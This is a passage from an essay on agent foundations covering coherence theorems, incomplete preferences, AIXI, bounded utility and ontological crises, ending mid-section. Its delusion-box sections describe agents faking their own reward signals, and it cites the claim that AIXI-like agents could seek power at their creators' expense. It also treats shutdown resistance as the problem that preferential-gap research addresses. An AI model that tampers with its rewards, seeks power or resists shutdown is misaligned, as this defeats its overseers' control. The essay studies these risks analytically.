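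A more ambitious reply is that an agent with incomplete preferences would want to complete them. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell imagine the agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. John gives pepperoni a utility of 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. David gives anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. They therefore can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

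The solution is a contract in which each sometimes gives up his veto. Suppose that without it John and David would get mushroom 40 per cent of the time, and anchovy and pepperoni 30 per cent each. The contract uses random numbers to decide who gives way. It shifts 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, so mushroom falls to 30 per cent, anchovy stays at 30 and pepperoni rises to 40. John's expected utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and David's from 1.9 to 2.0. Wentworth and Lorell argue that by repeatedly making such contracts, the pair will fill in their missing preferences until they act as a single maximiser.

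In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that this result depends on a "myopic veto rule", under which the agent turns down any trade that either John or David dislikes, whatever might follow. An agent that used another rule might have nothing to gain from the contract. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their setup is odd, because John and David ignore the future when they trade but think about it when they sign the contract. They also note that John and David might not agree on a contract if they expected different offers.

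In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops Thornley's side of the argument into a set of theorems. Among the plans it now finds acceptable, his agent picks one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier point. Petersen proves that this agent avoids both the losses its preferences would force on it and those they would merely permit, even when chance affects what happens. The proofs don't require the agent's preferences to be complete or even fully transitive, only that they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

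The agent might still come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen discusses a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will go. But this doesn't show that it prefers hay, because at the start it could have gone either way. A critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule simply makes the agent complete its preferences at the first step instead of gradually. The two sides agree about what the mule does, but not about whether choosing a plan and keeping to it amounts to acquiring a preference.

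The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* tests a way of training simple agents so that the best policy is to choose randomly between long and short runs and to earn as much reward as possible in either. An agent that follows this policy has no preference between runs of different lengths, on the paper's behavioural definition of preference.

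*Let's look for coherence theorems* instead tries to state the missing theorem precisely enough to prove or refute it. The conjecture is that, in a game with any number of turns, every strategy that doesn't maximise expected utility is dominated by some other strategy. The essay then gives a counterexample, a game with a hidden whole number in which the player can either pass or pick a number. Picking the hidden number loses, and picking any other number wins. Passing is not dominated, because any number that another strategy picks might be the hidden one.

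But passing doesn't maximise expected utility, whatever probabilities the player has. Suppose that losing is a million times as bad as winning is good. The probabilities of infinitely many numbers can't add up to more than 1, so some number has a probability below one in two million, and picking that number is better than passing. The same reasoning works as long as losing is only finitely bad. This counterexample doesn't depend on preferential gaps, because the player can rank losing, passing and winning.

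The player selects a number by pressing a button as many times as necessary, so the game has no maximum length. According to the essay, the conjecture is true when only the first action matters, and it is an open question when the number of turns has a fixed limit. One reader objected that someone who always passes is turning down an excellent bet, so perhaps the theorem should rule out more than dominated strategies. The author replied that calling the bet excellent assumes the player has probabilities, which is part of what the theorem was supposed to prove.

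### Would artificial agents avoid exploitation?

Bales treats the argument as a prediction about artificial general intelligence. He rejects all three premises he identifies: that a money pump supports each axiom, that advanced systems would avoid money pumps, and that knowing these systems maximise expected utility would help us predict what they do.

He suspects that the pump for completeness works for his purposes, because he wants to model how a system behaves, while Thornley is asking how it decides. His objection to the first premise is about continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would never give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. Nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees this agent a loss. At worst, it will pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten chance of C, and also to avoid a one-in-a-million chance. That may be a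 bad use of a penny, but it lowers the agent's risk. Gustafsson doesn't claim to have a compelling pump for continuity either.

Bales also doubts that immunity to money pumps is worth the effort. A pump only works if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Such a person could often use fraud or threats instead, which work just as well on an agent that satisfies every axiom. Satisfying the axioms also takes effort that developers could put into other abilities, and exact maximisation requires an impractical amount of computation when an agent describes the world in detail. Company boards operate in fierce competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic collective preferences even when each member's preferences are transitive.

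Removing a cycle can also make things worse by the agent's own standards. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor with transitive preferences. The successor can't share all three preferences, so it might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to exchange C for A, which the original system considers a change for the worse. An agent that wants its successor to pursue the same ends may therefore have a reason to keep the inconsistency.

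Like Shah, Bales rejects the last premise on the grounds that any behaviour maximises some utility function. He thinks the argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that the pressure to avoid exploitation will make advanced systems resemble maximisers more than they otherwise would.

### What the theorems take for granted

These arguments assume a set of outcomes, a single preference relation over them, and preferences that stay the same throughout the trades. So they would not show that an agent with a fixed goal can exist, even if every objection to them failed.

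The agent in the fruit example makes a loss only if the apple it ends up with is the same outcome, apart from the pennies, as the apple it started with. As Bales notes, we could instead suppose that it prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2 and an apple to a carrot at time 3. It then gets what it wants at every step, and its preferences contain no cycle. We can call the trades a loss only if we already know which differences between outcomes the agent cares about. The theorems don't explain how the agent acquired these categories, or how it recognises an outcome it has met before.

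The theorems also assume a single preference relation, and they don't explain what makes a physical system have one. If a three-member board votes in cycles, we can treat it as one agent with intransitive preferences or as three agents with transitive ones. Wentworth and Lorell's contract turns several preference relations into one, but its parties, John and David, each have a utility function before they sign it.

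The most important assumption here is that the agent's preferences stay constant. Bales describes a democracy in which one government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z, and the one after that prefers Z to X. The country could pay for a series of trades that returned it to where it started, even though each government's preferences were transitive. We can't tell from the trades alone whether an agent has cyclical preferences or changed its preferences between trades. The money pump proves inconsistency only if the agent had all three preferences the whole time. Petersen makes this assumption explicit by defining preference stability in his framework.

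The risk of such losses gives an agent a reason to want stable preferences, but doesn't show that it can have them. An agent that expected to change its mind could also avoid the loss by refusing the first trade. The argument that incomplete preferences will become complete implies that preferences will change. At most, it shows that this incentive to change disappears once the preferences are complete, and other causes of change could remain.

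The theorems therefore describe what an agent with stable preferences would be like if there were one. Ranking lotteries by the expected amount of diamond satisfies the axioms, but an agent also has to form beliefs from its percepts and find the actions that rank highest. Levine points out that the classical picture assumes unlimited computation for both tasks, because the agent has to update its beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large number of possible futures. Even with unlimited computation, someone would have to specify how the agent turns percepts into actions, because the axioms don't.

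## Does AIXI show that such an agent is possible?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that specifies how to turn percepts into actions. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The agent starts out knowing only that some computer program could generate its environment. It learns from its percepts and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because one formula contains the whole decision rule, AIXI is an obvious place to look for a proof that an agent with a fixed goal is possible, at least in the sense that such an agent can be described without contradiction.

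### How AIXI chooses

At each step, AIXI takes an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The reward is a number, usually between 0 and 1. The agent's history is the record of all its actions and percepts so far.

AIXI's hypotheses about its environment are computer programs that take a sequence of actions as input and output a sequence of percepts. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves the weight. These weights come from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. They add up to at most 1, because no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid program. When a percept arrives, AIXI discards every program that would have output something else, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

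Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) gives the rule for an agent that lives for m steps. If we write a for actions, e for percepts and r for rewards, AIXI's action at step k is

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after each operator show what it ranges over. The final sum covers every program q that would output the percepts e₁ to eₘ in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ, and ℓ(q) is the length of q. This sum measures how likely that sequence of percepts is. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. Each Σ(e) adds up the results for all the percepts that might come next, and each max(a) then selects the best action given the percepts so far. The argmax at the front returns the best action instead of its value. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) has a version that multiplies a reward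 j steps away by γ^j, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so distant rewards count for less.

Suppose AIXI operates two furnaces, and its reward is the reading on a scale that weighs the diamond made at each step. The old furnace makes half a kilogram per step. AIXI has never used the new one, and only two programs fit its history. In program A, which is 10 bits long, the new furnace makes nothing. In program B, which is 12 bits long, it makes a kilogram per step. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, so A has probability 0.8 and B has probability 0.2.

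With one step left, the old furnace has an expected reward of 0.5 and the new one 0.2, so AIXI uses the old one. With ten steps left, the old furnace would earn 5 in total. If AIXI tries the new furnace first, it will learn which program is right. If B is right, AIXI will stay with the new furnace and earn 10. If A is right, AIXI will earn nothing on the first step, then return to the old furnace and earn 4.5 over the other nine. The expected total is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6, so AIXI tries the new furnace. The formula has no separate rule for exploration. AIXI explores here because what it learns raises its expected reward on later steps by more than the expected reward it gives up on the first.

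### What AIXI is optimal at

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI across all computable environments, weighted as above, but other agents can do better in a particular environment. For example, if program A is true, an agent that never tries the new furnace earns 5, while AIXI earns 4.5. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy for the weighted mixture of environments, so AIXI is optimal on average by definition.

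Hutter expected something stronger, that no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster, though he admitted that it was hard even to say what one should expect of such an agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) summarises what has been shown. AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. It is also self-optimising, in that if a single policy would eventually do as well as possible in every environment of some class, an agent of AIXI's kind that averages over that class will too. But a conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment turned out to be false for some choices of the initial weights.

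This can happen with the furnaces. The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language that made B seven bits longer than A instead of two, B's probability would be below 1 per cent, and trying the new furnace with ten steps left would have an expected total of about 4.5. AIXI would keep using the old furnace, which works the same way in both programs, so even if B were true, it would never find out. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that extra exploration can reduce the problem. In one method, Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random, with the probability it assigns to each, and acts for a while as if that environment were real.

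All of these results require the true environment to be computable. They also treat AIXI as a Cartesian agent, so nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy (*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). AIXI isn't computable, so it can't appear among its own hypotheses.

No machine could carry out AIXI's calculation, because it would have to run infinitely many programs. Some of these never output their next percept, and no general method can identify all of those in advance. The best approximations produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on a nearly optimal action, but nobody can tell in general when it has settled. AIXI is therefore no evidence that an agent with a fixed goal is feasible.

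AIXI might still show that such an agent is possible. It chooses actions based on its beliefs and expected rewards, so it meets the first of the five demands. If it has a fixed lifetime, its preferences are constant, because it always maximises the total reward up to the same final step. If it lives forever, they are less clearly constant. Mennen explains that Hutter handles this case by limiting how far AIXI looks ahead, and that this limit changes from step to step. AIXI might then plan to give up reward now for more at step 100, but later abandon the plan because it has started to count step 200 as well. A constant discount factor avoids this. But AIXI fails the demand that its preferences concern the world, because it maximises a number in its percepts.

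### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) asks what agents like AIXI would do if they could control their own percepts. It divides the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box" between the inner environment and the agent. At each step the agent sends an action to the inner environment and a program to the box. The program can change the inner environment's output before it reaches the agent as a percept. At first the box changes nothing. An agent that makes diamond could program the box to show any weight on the scale.

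Ring and Orseau consider four agents with different utility functions. They assume that each agent has explored enough to assign a high probability, P, to the box's existence.

The reinforcement-learning agent is the most like AIXI, because its utility is its reward. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. If P is the probability it assigns to the box existing, using the box is worth at least P per step. Let r be the average reward it would get without the box, assuming the box exists. If the box doesn't exist, the agent might get as much as 1 by acting normally, so not using the box is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better once P is above 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.6, the agent will switch to the box by the time P reaches about 71 per cent.

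The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the utility halves with every step of delay. It programs the box to output the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If real success takes ten steps and faked success takes three, the agent will use the box even if P is just over 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128. The box is more attractive when the goal is harder to reach, because real success takes longer.

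The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is hard to predict, so once the agent thinks the box probably exists, it programs the box to output something simple. It then makes no more mistakes and learns nothing more about the inner environment.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It already knows what its own program will make the box output, so only observations from the inner environment can help it distinguish between the environments that contain a box. Ring and Orseau conclude that an optimal knowledge-seeker won't use the box all the time, and they expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly.

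They present most of this as "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. The reinforcement-learning case hardly needs a theorem, though, because an agent that maximises a number in its percepts will set that number itself if it can. The knowledge-seeker avoids the box but has no preference about the condition of the inner environment. It would be as interested in a world full of diamond as in one with none, if it could learn as much from each.

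The reinforcement-learning agent only has to replace its reward when it uses the box, so it can still observe the rest of the world, act on it and cause harm. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the drive to maximise rewards would arguably lead AIXI to seek power, whatever rewards its creators chose and even at their expense. An agent can therefore have large, systematic effects on the world even when its final preferences are about something other than the world.

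### Three ways to change the utility function

The simplest repair is to replace the total reward in AIXI's formula with a utility function on whole histories of actions and percepts. The program sent to the delusion box is part of the agent's action, so the function can assign low utility to histories in which the agent uses the box to fake its percepts. Mennen considers this only slightly better than rewards, because the agent would exploit any loophole in the function. If the function penalised programming the box but not paying somebody to put a photograph in front of the camera, the agent would pay for the photograph. The designers would need to know in advance which histories indicate real diamond and every way the evidence could mislead.

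In 2012 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed defining the utility function in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its history, then calculates utility from the model's state. If the model contains a vault, a camera and a delusion box, utility can depend on the contents of the vault. The agent then gains nothing by changing the camera's picture, and doing so makes its model harder to keep accurate. The designers don't have to list the ways an agent could tamper with its observations, but they do need a description of diamond that will match something in whatever model the agent learns. Hibbard accepted that this method wouldn't work in an arbitrary environment.

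Mennen's own repair makes the utility function depend on the program that generates the world. If the environment is a program, that program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, whether or not the agent observes it. AIXI's formula already contains a sum over programs, so he moves the total reward inside this sum and replaces it with U(q, a₁ … aₘ), the utility of what happens when program q runs with those actions. The end of the formula changes from

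[rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

to

Σ(q) U(q, a₁ … aₘ) × 2^(−ℓ(q))

and everything before it stays the same.

Suppose an agent can either run a furnace that makes a kilogram of diamond with probability 0.8 or fake a full reading on the scale. AIXI's expected reward is 0.8 for running the furnace and 1 for faking the reading, so it fakes the reading. If U is the number of kilograms of diamond in the world that q generates, the expected utility for Mennen's agent is 0.8 for running the furnace and 0 for faking the reading, so it runs the furnace. It prefers real diamond even if it will never perceive the difference. Mennen concludes that such an agent will not manipulate its percepts for their own sake.

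For a finite lifetime, this agent is also a special case of one with a utility function on histories. If we assign each complete history the average of U over all the programs that fit it, weighted by 2^(−ℓ(q)), the agent will make the same choices. The domain of the function is therefore not the main obstacle. A function on histories can represent a concern for diamond if its designers know how much diamond to expect given any history, and Mennen's construction shows how they could calculate this. The calculation requires them to be able to determine, for any program, how much diamond there is in the world it generates.

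The repair also requires the agent to have a program that models the world, from which U can calculate the amount of diamond. *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes a different universal agent, AIQI, which learns to predict its future total reward directly, without such a model.

Even with a suitable U, the agent's choices can depend on things it will never observe. For example, two programs might output the same percepts whatever the agent does. In the first, which is 100 bits long, pulling a lever makes one kilogram of diamond. In the second, which is 110 bits long, pushing the lever makes 2,000 kilograms in a place the agent can't observe. The first program has 1,024 times the weight of the second, and no evidence will ever change that ratio. If utility is the amount of diamond and other programs don't affect the choice, the agent will push the lever, because 2,000 is more than 1,024. Longer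 programs can describe much larger amounts, so the agent's expected utility may not exist.

### When expected utility doesn't exist

Expected utility is a sum, and a sum with infinitely many terms may not have a finite value. If an agent gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to outcomes with utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, each outcome adds 1 to the sum, so the sum is infinite. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proved that with beliefs like AIXI's, a computable utility function has finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded, that is, its values stay between two fixed limits.

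Peter de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that interact with their environments repeatedly. He assumes that the agent gives every computable environment some probability, and that a program can calculate a lower limit for that probability from the environment's description. Utility depends on the agent's infinite sequence of percepts. It must also be "computably unbounded", which means roughly that a program can find finite sequences of percepts that guarantee a utility as high as anyone likes. The proof works as follows:

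1. Given any number, a program searches until it finds a sequence of percepts that guarantees at least that much utility. The sequence begins with everything the agent has perceived so far.
2. For every program that prints a number, there is an environment that outputs a sequence whose utility is at least that number, whatever the agent does.
3. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. However fast a computable function grows, B(n) exceeds it for infinitely many values of n.
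4. The probabilities of these environments can't shrink faster than some computable function allows, so for infinitely many of them, utility times probability is at least 1.
5. A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 has no finite value. Expected utility is therefore either infinite or undefined.

If an agent's utility function is computably unbounded in both directions, its expected utility is undefined. It remains undefined however much the agent observes, because the environments used in the proof are consistent with everything the agent has perceived. These environments also ignore the agent's actions, so expected utility is undefined for every policy and the agent can't use it to compare policies.

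This may be a problem for the diamond maximiser, whose utility grows without limit as the amount of diamond does. De Blanc's theorem doesn't cover it directly, because the maximiser's utility depends on the world and not on its percepts. De Blanc says that in such cases the result will depend on the particular utility function, though it may be possible to extend his argument. The argument probably extends to diamond if the agent's hypotheses include short programs that generate worlds with enormous amounts of it.

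He mentions other ways to avoid this problem. The agent could ignore some computable environments, which for the diamond maximiser might mean ruling out worlds above a certain size before it has learned any physics. It could also have a utility function that no program can compute. For example, if the utility of a sequence of percepts is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, utility is unbounded but expected utility is finite.

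De Blanc's simplest solution is a bounded utility function, which guarantees that expected utility is finite. For the diamond maximiser we could use D/(D + 1), where D is the number of tonnes. One tonne has a utility of 0.5, nine tonnes have 0.9, and no amount reaches 1. Like the cautious furnace-builder whose utility was a square root, this agent prefers more diamond to less without maximising the expected amount. It would rather have nine tonnes for certain than an 89 per cent chance of any larger amount.

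### An optimal policy for every continuous utility function

An agent that lives forever may have no best policy, even if its utility function is bounded. In an example from Mennen, the agent chooses a or b at every step. If it first chooses b at step n, its utility is 1 − 1/n, and if it never chooses b, its utility is 0. Waiting until step 10 gives 0.9 and waiting until step 100 gives 0.99, so it is always better to wait. Mennen's agent would wait forever and end up with 0. He suggests that it could instead start by picking a policy that comes within some tiny amount of the highest possible value, and then stick to it.

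Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous. This means that as a history gets longer, the difference that later events can make to its utility must shrink towards zero. In Mennen's example it doesn't shrink, because however long the agent has waited, its utility can still turn out to be 0 or almost 1. A utility function that adds up rewards, counting each step half as much as the one before, is continuous because everything after step 20 affects the total by less than one part in a million.

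Their existence result has these conditions:

- The agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step.
- The utility function gives a non-negative number to every history of actions and percepts, including histories that end, and is continuous.
- The agent's beliefs are a weighted mixture, like AIXI's, of all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below.

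Under these conditions, at least one policy achieves the maximum expected utility, even if none of the utility comes from rewards. Wyeth and Hutter outline a proof that uses continuity and the compactness of the set of histories. The set is compact because there are only finitely many options at each step. In the post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs. That is not much reason to doubt that such a policy exists, because the argument is a standard kind in mathematics.

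The result is consistent with de Blanc's theorem because requiring continuity excludes the unbounded utility functions that cause the problem in that theorem. With finitely many options at each step, every continuous utility function is bounded. Suppose there were no upper limit on the utilities of histories. In a sequence of histories with ever-higher utilities, infinitely many would share the same first step, infinitely many of those would share the same second step, and so on. Following the shared steps gives a single infinite history. Histories that match it for any given number of steps could still have utilities above any limit, but continuity requires their utilities to approach that of the infinite history as they match it for longer.

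Requiring continuity also excludes some ordinary preferences. Suppose an immortal agent gets utility 1 if its camera never shows an empty vault and 0 otherwise. After a million years with a full vault, its utility could still be 0 or 1, so the utility function isn't continuous. Continuity guarantees that an optimal policy exists, but one may exist without it, for instance if the agent can make sure the vault stays full.

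Extending utility to histories that end also raises a problem about what the agent believes. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argued that the missing probability is naturally read as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to read it as ignorance about what comes next. One way to handle ignorance is for the agent to assume the worst continuation consistent with its history.

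Whether an agent treats the end of the interaction as death or as ignorance can change what it does. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1. If the end is death, always choosing the risky action has a value of 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe one. If the end is ignorance, the agent assumes the worst case, which is a reward of 1 at every later step because this environment has no smaller reward. Always choosing the risky action then has a value of 4/3, so the agent prefers it. The rewards are the same in both cases, so specifying a goal for the agent includes deciding what its utility is when its predictions end.

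The ignorance reading has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate a continuous utility function from below, a program can also approximate the expected utility of the best policy from below. The agent still isn't computable, because choosing the best action requires comparing true values, and an approximation from below never shows how much higher the true value might be.

Wyeth and Hutter's result shows that an agent can have fixed preferences over its own actions and percepts, and a policy that satisfies them as well as possible given its beliefs. The preferences stay fixed because the definition contains only one utility function. The result doesn't extend to preferences over states of affairs, since two worlds that produce the same history have the same utility.

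Mennen's earlier theorem comes closer to the agent in question, because it covers an agent whose preferences are about the world. He proves that if U is bounded, and is continuous in the agent's actions for each program, then the agent achieves the highest expected utility that any policy could, given its beliefs, even over an infinite lifetime. The proof assumes a Cartesian agent with unlimited computation, but its main gap is that it takes U as given. To build the diamond maximiser, someone would have to specify a U that identifies the diamond in every program that might generate the agent's percepts. Yudkowsky defined diamond in terms of carbon nuclei and covalent bonds, but a program could produce the same percepts without representing either, and it is unclear what his definition would refer to in that program.

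## Can a goal stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes?

An agent's ontology consists of the kinds of things and states that its model contains. An agent that learns will sometimes replace its ontology with a better one. If its goal is a utility function defined on the old states, the function has no values for the new ones. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

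De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, so if the agent adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may contain no atoms. The agent then can't use its utility function until somebody translates the function into the new ontology.

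Agents like AIXI, whose utility depends on percepts, never face this problem, because their possible percepts stay the same whatever they learn. The diamond maximiser can't avoid it this way, because its preferences have to be about the world.

### A translation between two models

De Blanc's method is for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a percept that depends on the new state. Chance may play a part in both. The old and new models have different states but the same possible actions and percepts. The method has five steps:

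1. Choose a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ that does the same in the other direction.
2. Check the maps against the dynamics. Translate a new state into old ones with φ, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back with ψ. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. Repeat this for every state and action, and in the other direction.
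3. Check the maps against the percepts. A state and its translation should lead to similar percepts.
4. Add up all the differences, and adjust φ and ψ to make the total as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities.

In symbols, the total to minimise is

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

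Here T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the old and new models' probabilities for where action x leads, and A₀ and A₁ are their probabilities for percepts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all states. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation to the first.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes to be four squares long. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. He ran a search ten times from random starting points, found several different solutions, and reported the best:

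| New square | Old square according to φ | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore walks to the new right end, which is what most people would expect.

The translation works less well in the middle of the corridor. An agent that moves right from new square 2 will arrive on new square 3. The map φ turns new square 2 into old square 2, and the old model predicts a move to old square 3. But ψ turns old square 3 into new square 4 with a probability of 0.715 and new square 3 with a probability of 0.283. This error doesn't affect an agent that wants to be at the right end. But if the agent had wanted to be on old square 3, the method would give new square 4 a utility of 1 and new square 3 a utility of about 0.5, a ranking that the original goal didn't contain.

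De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It doesn't cover continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, or agents that get new sensors or motors. It also assumes that the old and new models will be similar because both describe the same reality, but they may not be if a new theory is very different from the one it replaces.

### Diamond after nuclear physics

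Even in the corridor, there is more than one way to extend the goal. "The right end" and "the fourth square from the left" describe the same square when there are four squares, but different squares when there are five. De Blanc concedes that the fourth square, one step from the right end, would be a just about plausible goal. His method selects the right end because the agent's percepts there match those it previously received at its goal.

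*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Yudkowsky's website Arbital, describes a similar problem for an agent whose goal is to make diamond. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about their nuclei. Their agent represents a carbon atom by the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it, and its utility function counts the 6s that have exactly four other 6s on their lists. Experiments then show that atoms have parts, which this representation leaves out.

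If the agent can only consider universes of indivisible atoms, it can't adopt nuclear physics. The simplest hypothesis that fits the experiments will be that a huge computer, made of indivisible atoms, simulates nuclear physics and controls the agent's camera. The agent will then try to make diamond in the universe outside this computer, and it isn't obvious what this would lead it to do. Arbital notes that an agent that assigns zero probability to universes of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in them but doesn't care what happens in them. We could therefore describe this agent as caring only about diamond made of indivisible atoms.

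It would be more sensible for the agent to decide that its carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has proposed a formula for it. The agent would also have to decide about isotopes. Carbon-12 has six neutrons and carbon-14 has eight, but they form the same chemical bonds. The old definition could be extended in at least three ways:

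| What counts as a carbon atom | Carbon-12 diamond | Carbon-14 diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Any nucleus with six protons | Counts | Counts |
| Only a nucleus with six protons and six neutrons | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Only an indivisible atom of the old kind | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

All three can leave the utility of every history in the old model unchanged, because that model contained no nuclei. Any other function on the new histories could do the same, including one that counts rubies. Suppose the agent can make either 5 tonnes of carbon-12 diamond or 8 tonnes of carbon-14 diamond, and only the first year matters, so radioactive decay has little effect. The agent should make the carbon-14 diamond if any nucleus with six protons counts, but the carbon-12 diamond if neutrons matter.

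Learning more physics won't settle this, because the agent may already know everything about both isotopes. Arbital compares the question to whether a chimpanzee is a person. People can agree about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still disagree about how much to care about it. To say that the agent has kept the same goal, we need a criterion that allows only some extensions.

### The same facts in the world

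One criterion is that the agent should keep pursuing the same external facts when its representation of them changes. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) attributes this formulation to Yudkowsky. The criterion fits the idea that the goal was always about real stones, which didn't change when somebody discovered protons.

But the agent's old concept must already have referred to something definite. Wentworth explains in *The Pointers Problem* why this is hard to guarantee. Most of what people value is latent variables, which are things a model infers instead of observing directly, such as trees, atoms and other people's happiness. People care about the actual values of these variables, not just their estimates of them. For example, someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if she will never find out whether he is.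 Yet people's preferences don't take a complete physical description of the world as their input, since people had preferences long before they knew about quantum fields.

Wentworth therefore asks what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to a given latent variable, and what "corresponds" means. He is mainly concerned with an AI that has to act on a human's values. The AI's predictions may be wrong if it uses the human's model of the world, but the things the human values may not appear in a better model. An agent that has replaced its own model faces the same choice between its old model and its new one.

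Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to the variable. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy a person who wants ghosts to be happy. By contrast, examining one tree tells us something about others, so even an alien with a very different model could discover the pattern. Carbon is more like trees than ghosts, but natural carbon is about 99 per cent carbon-12, with some carbon-13 and traces of carbon-14. The samples that gave the agent its concept therefore fit both "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons, with rare impurities". An agent that wants to preserve the external facts its goal was about still has to decide which facts those were.

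### The same verdicts on old cases

An easier test is whether the new utility function agrees with the old one wherever the old one applied. The three definitions of carbon all pass this test, so it is too weak. Everyday goals can also agree for a long time before they diverge. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of two goals with similar meanings, "eat out less" and "cook at home more". Someone who lives alone may not need to distinguish them until she moves in with a friend who cooks every night.

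*The syntax and semantics of goals* also discusses changes to a model that preserve the agent's optimal behaviour. A driver can leave bicycle paths out of her model of a city because they would never change her route. Checking that optimal behaviour stays the same is a good test for simplifying a model, but it is less useful when a new model reveals new options. An agent that had never heard of isotopes had no optimal way of dealing with them for the new model to preserve.

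An agent may also create the new cases itself. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed encoding of values will fail to fit situations that the AI system itself creates. Its example is honesty. Once millions of people use language models to write, it matters ethically whether a person or a machine wrote a text, a question that did not arise when developers encoded honesty. The meaning of "diamond" depends less on social practice, but an agent that turns as much matter as possible into diamond will probably still produce materials that nobody considered when defining its goal.

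### The structure that explains the old cases

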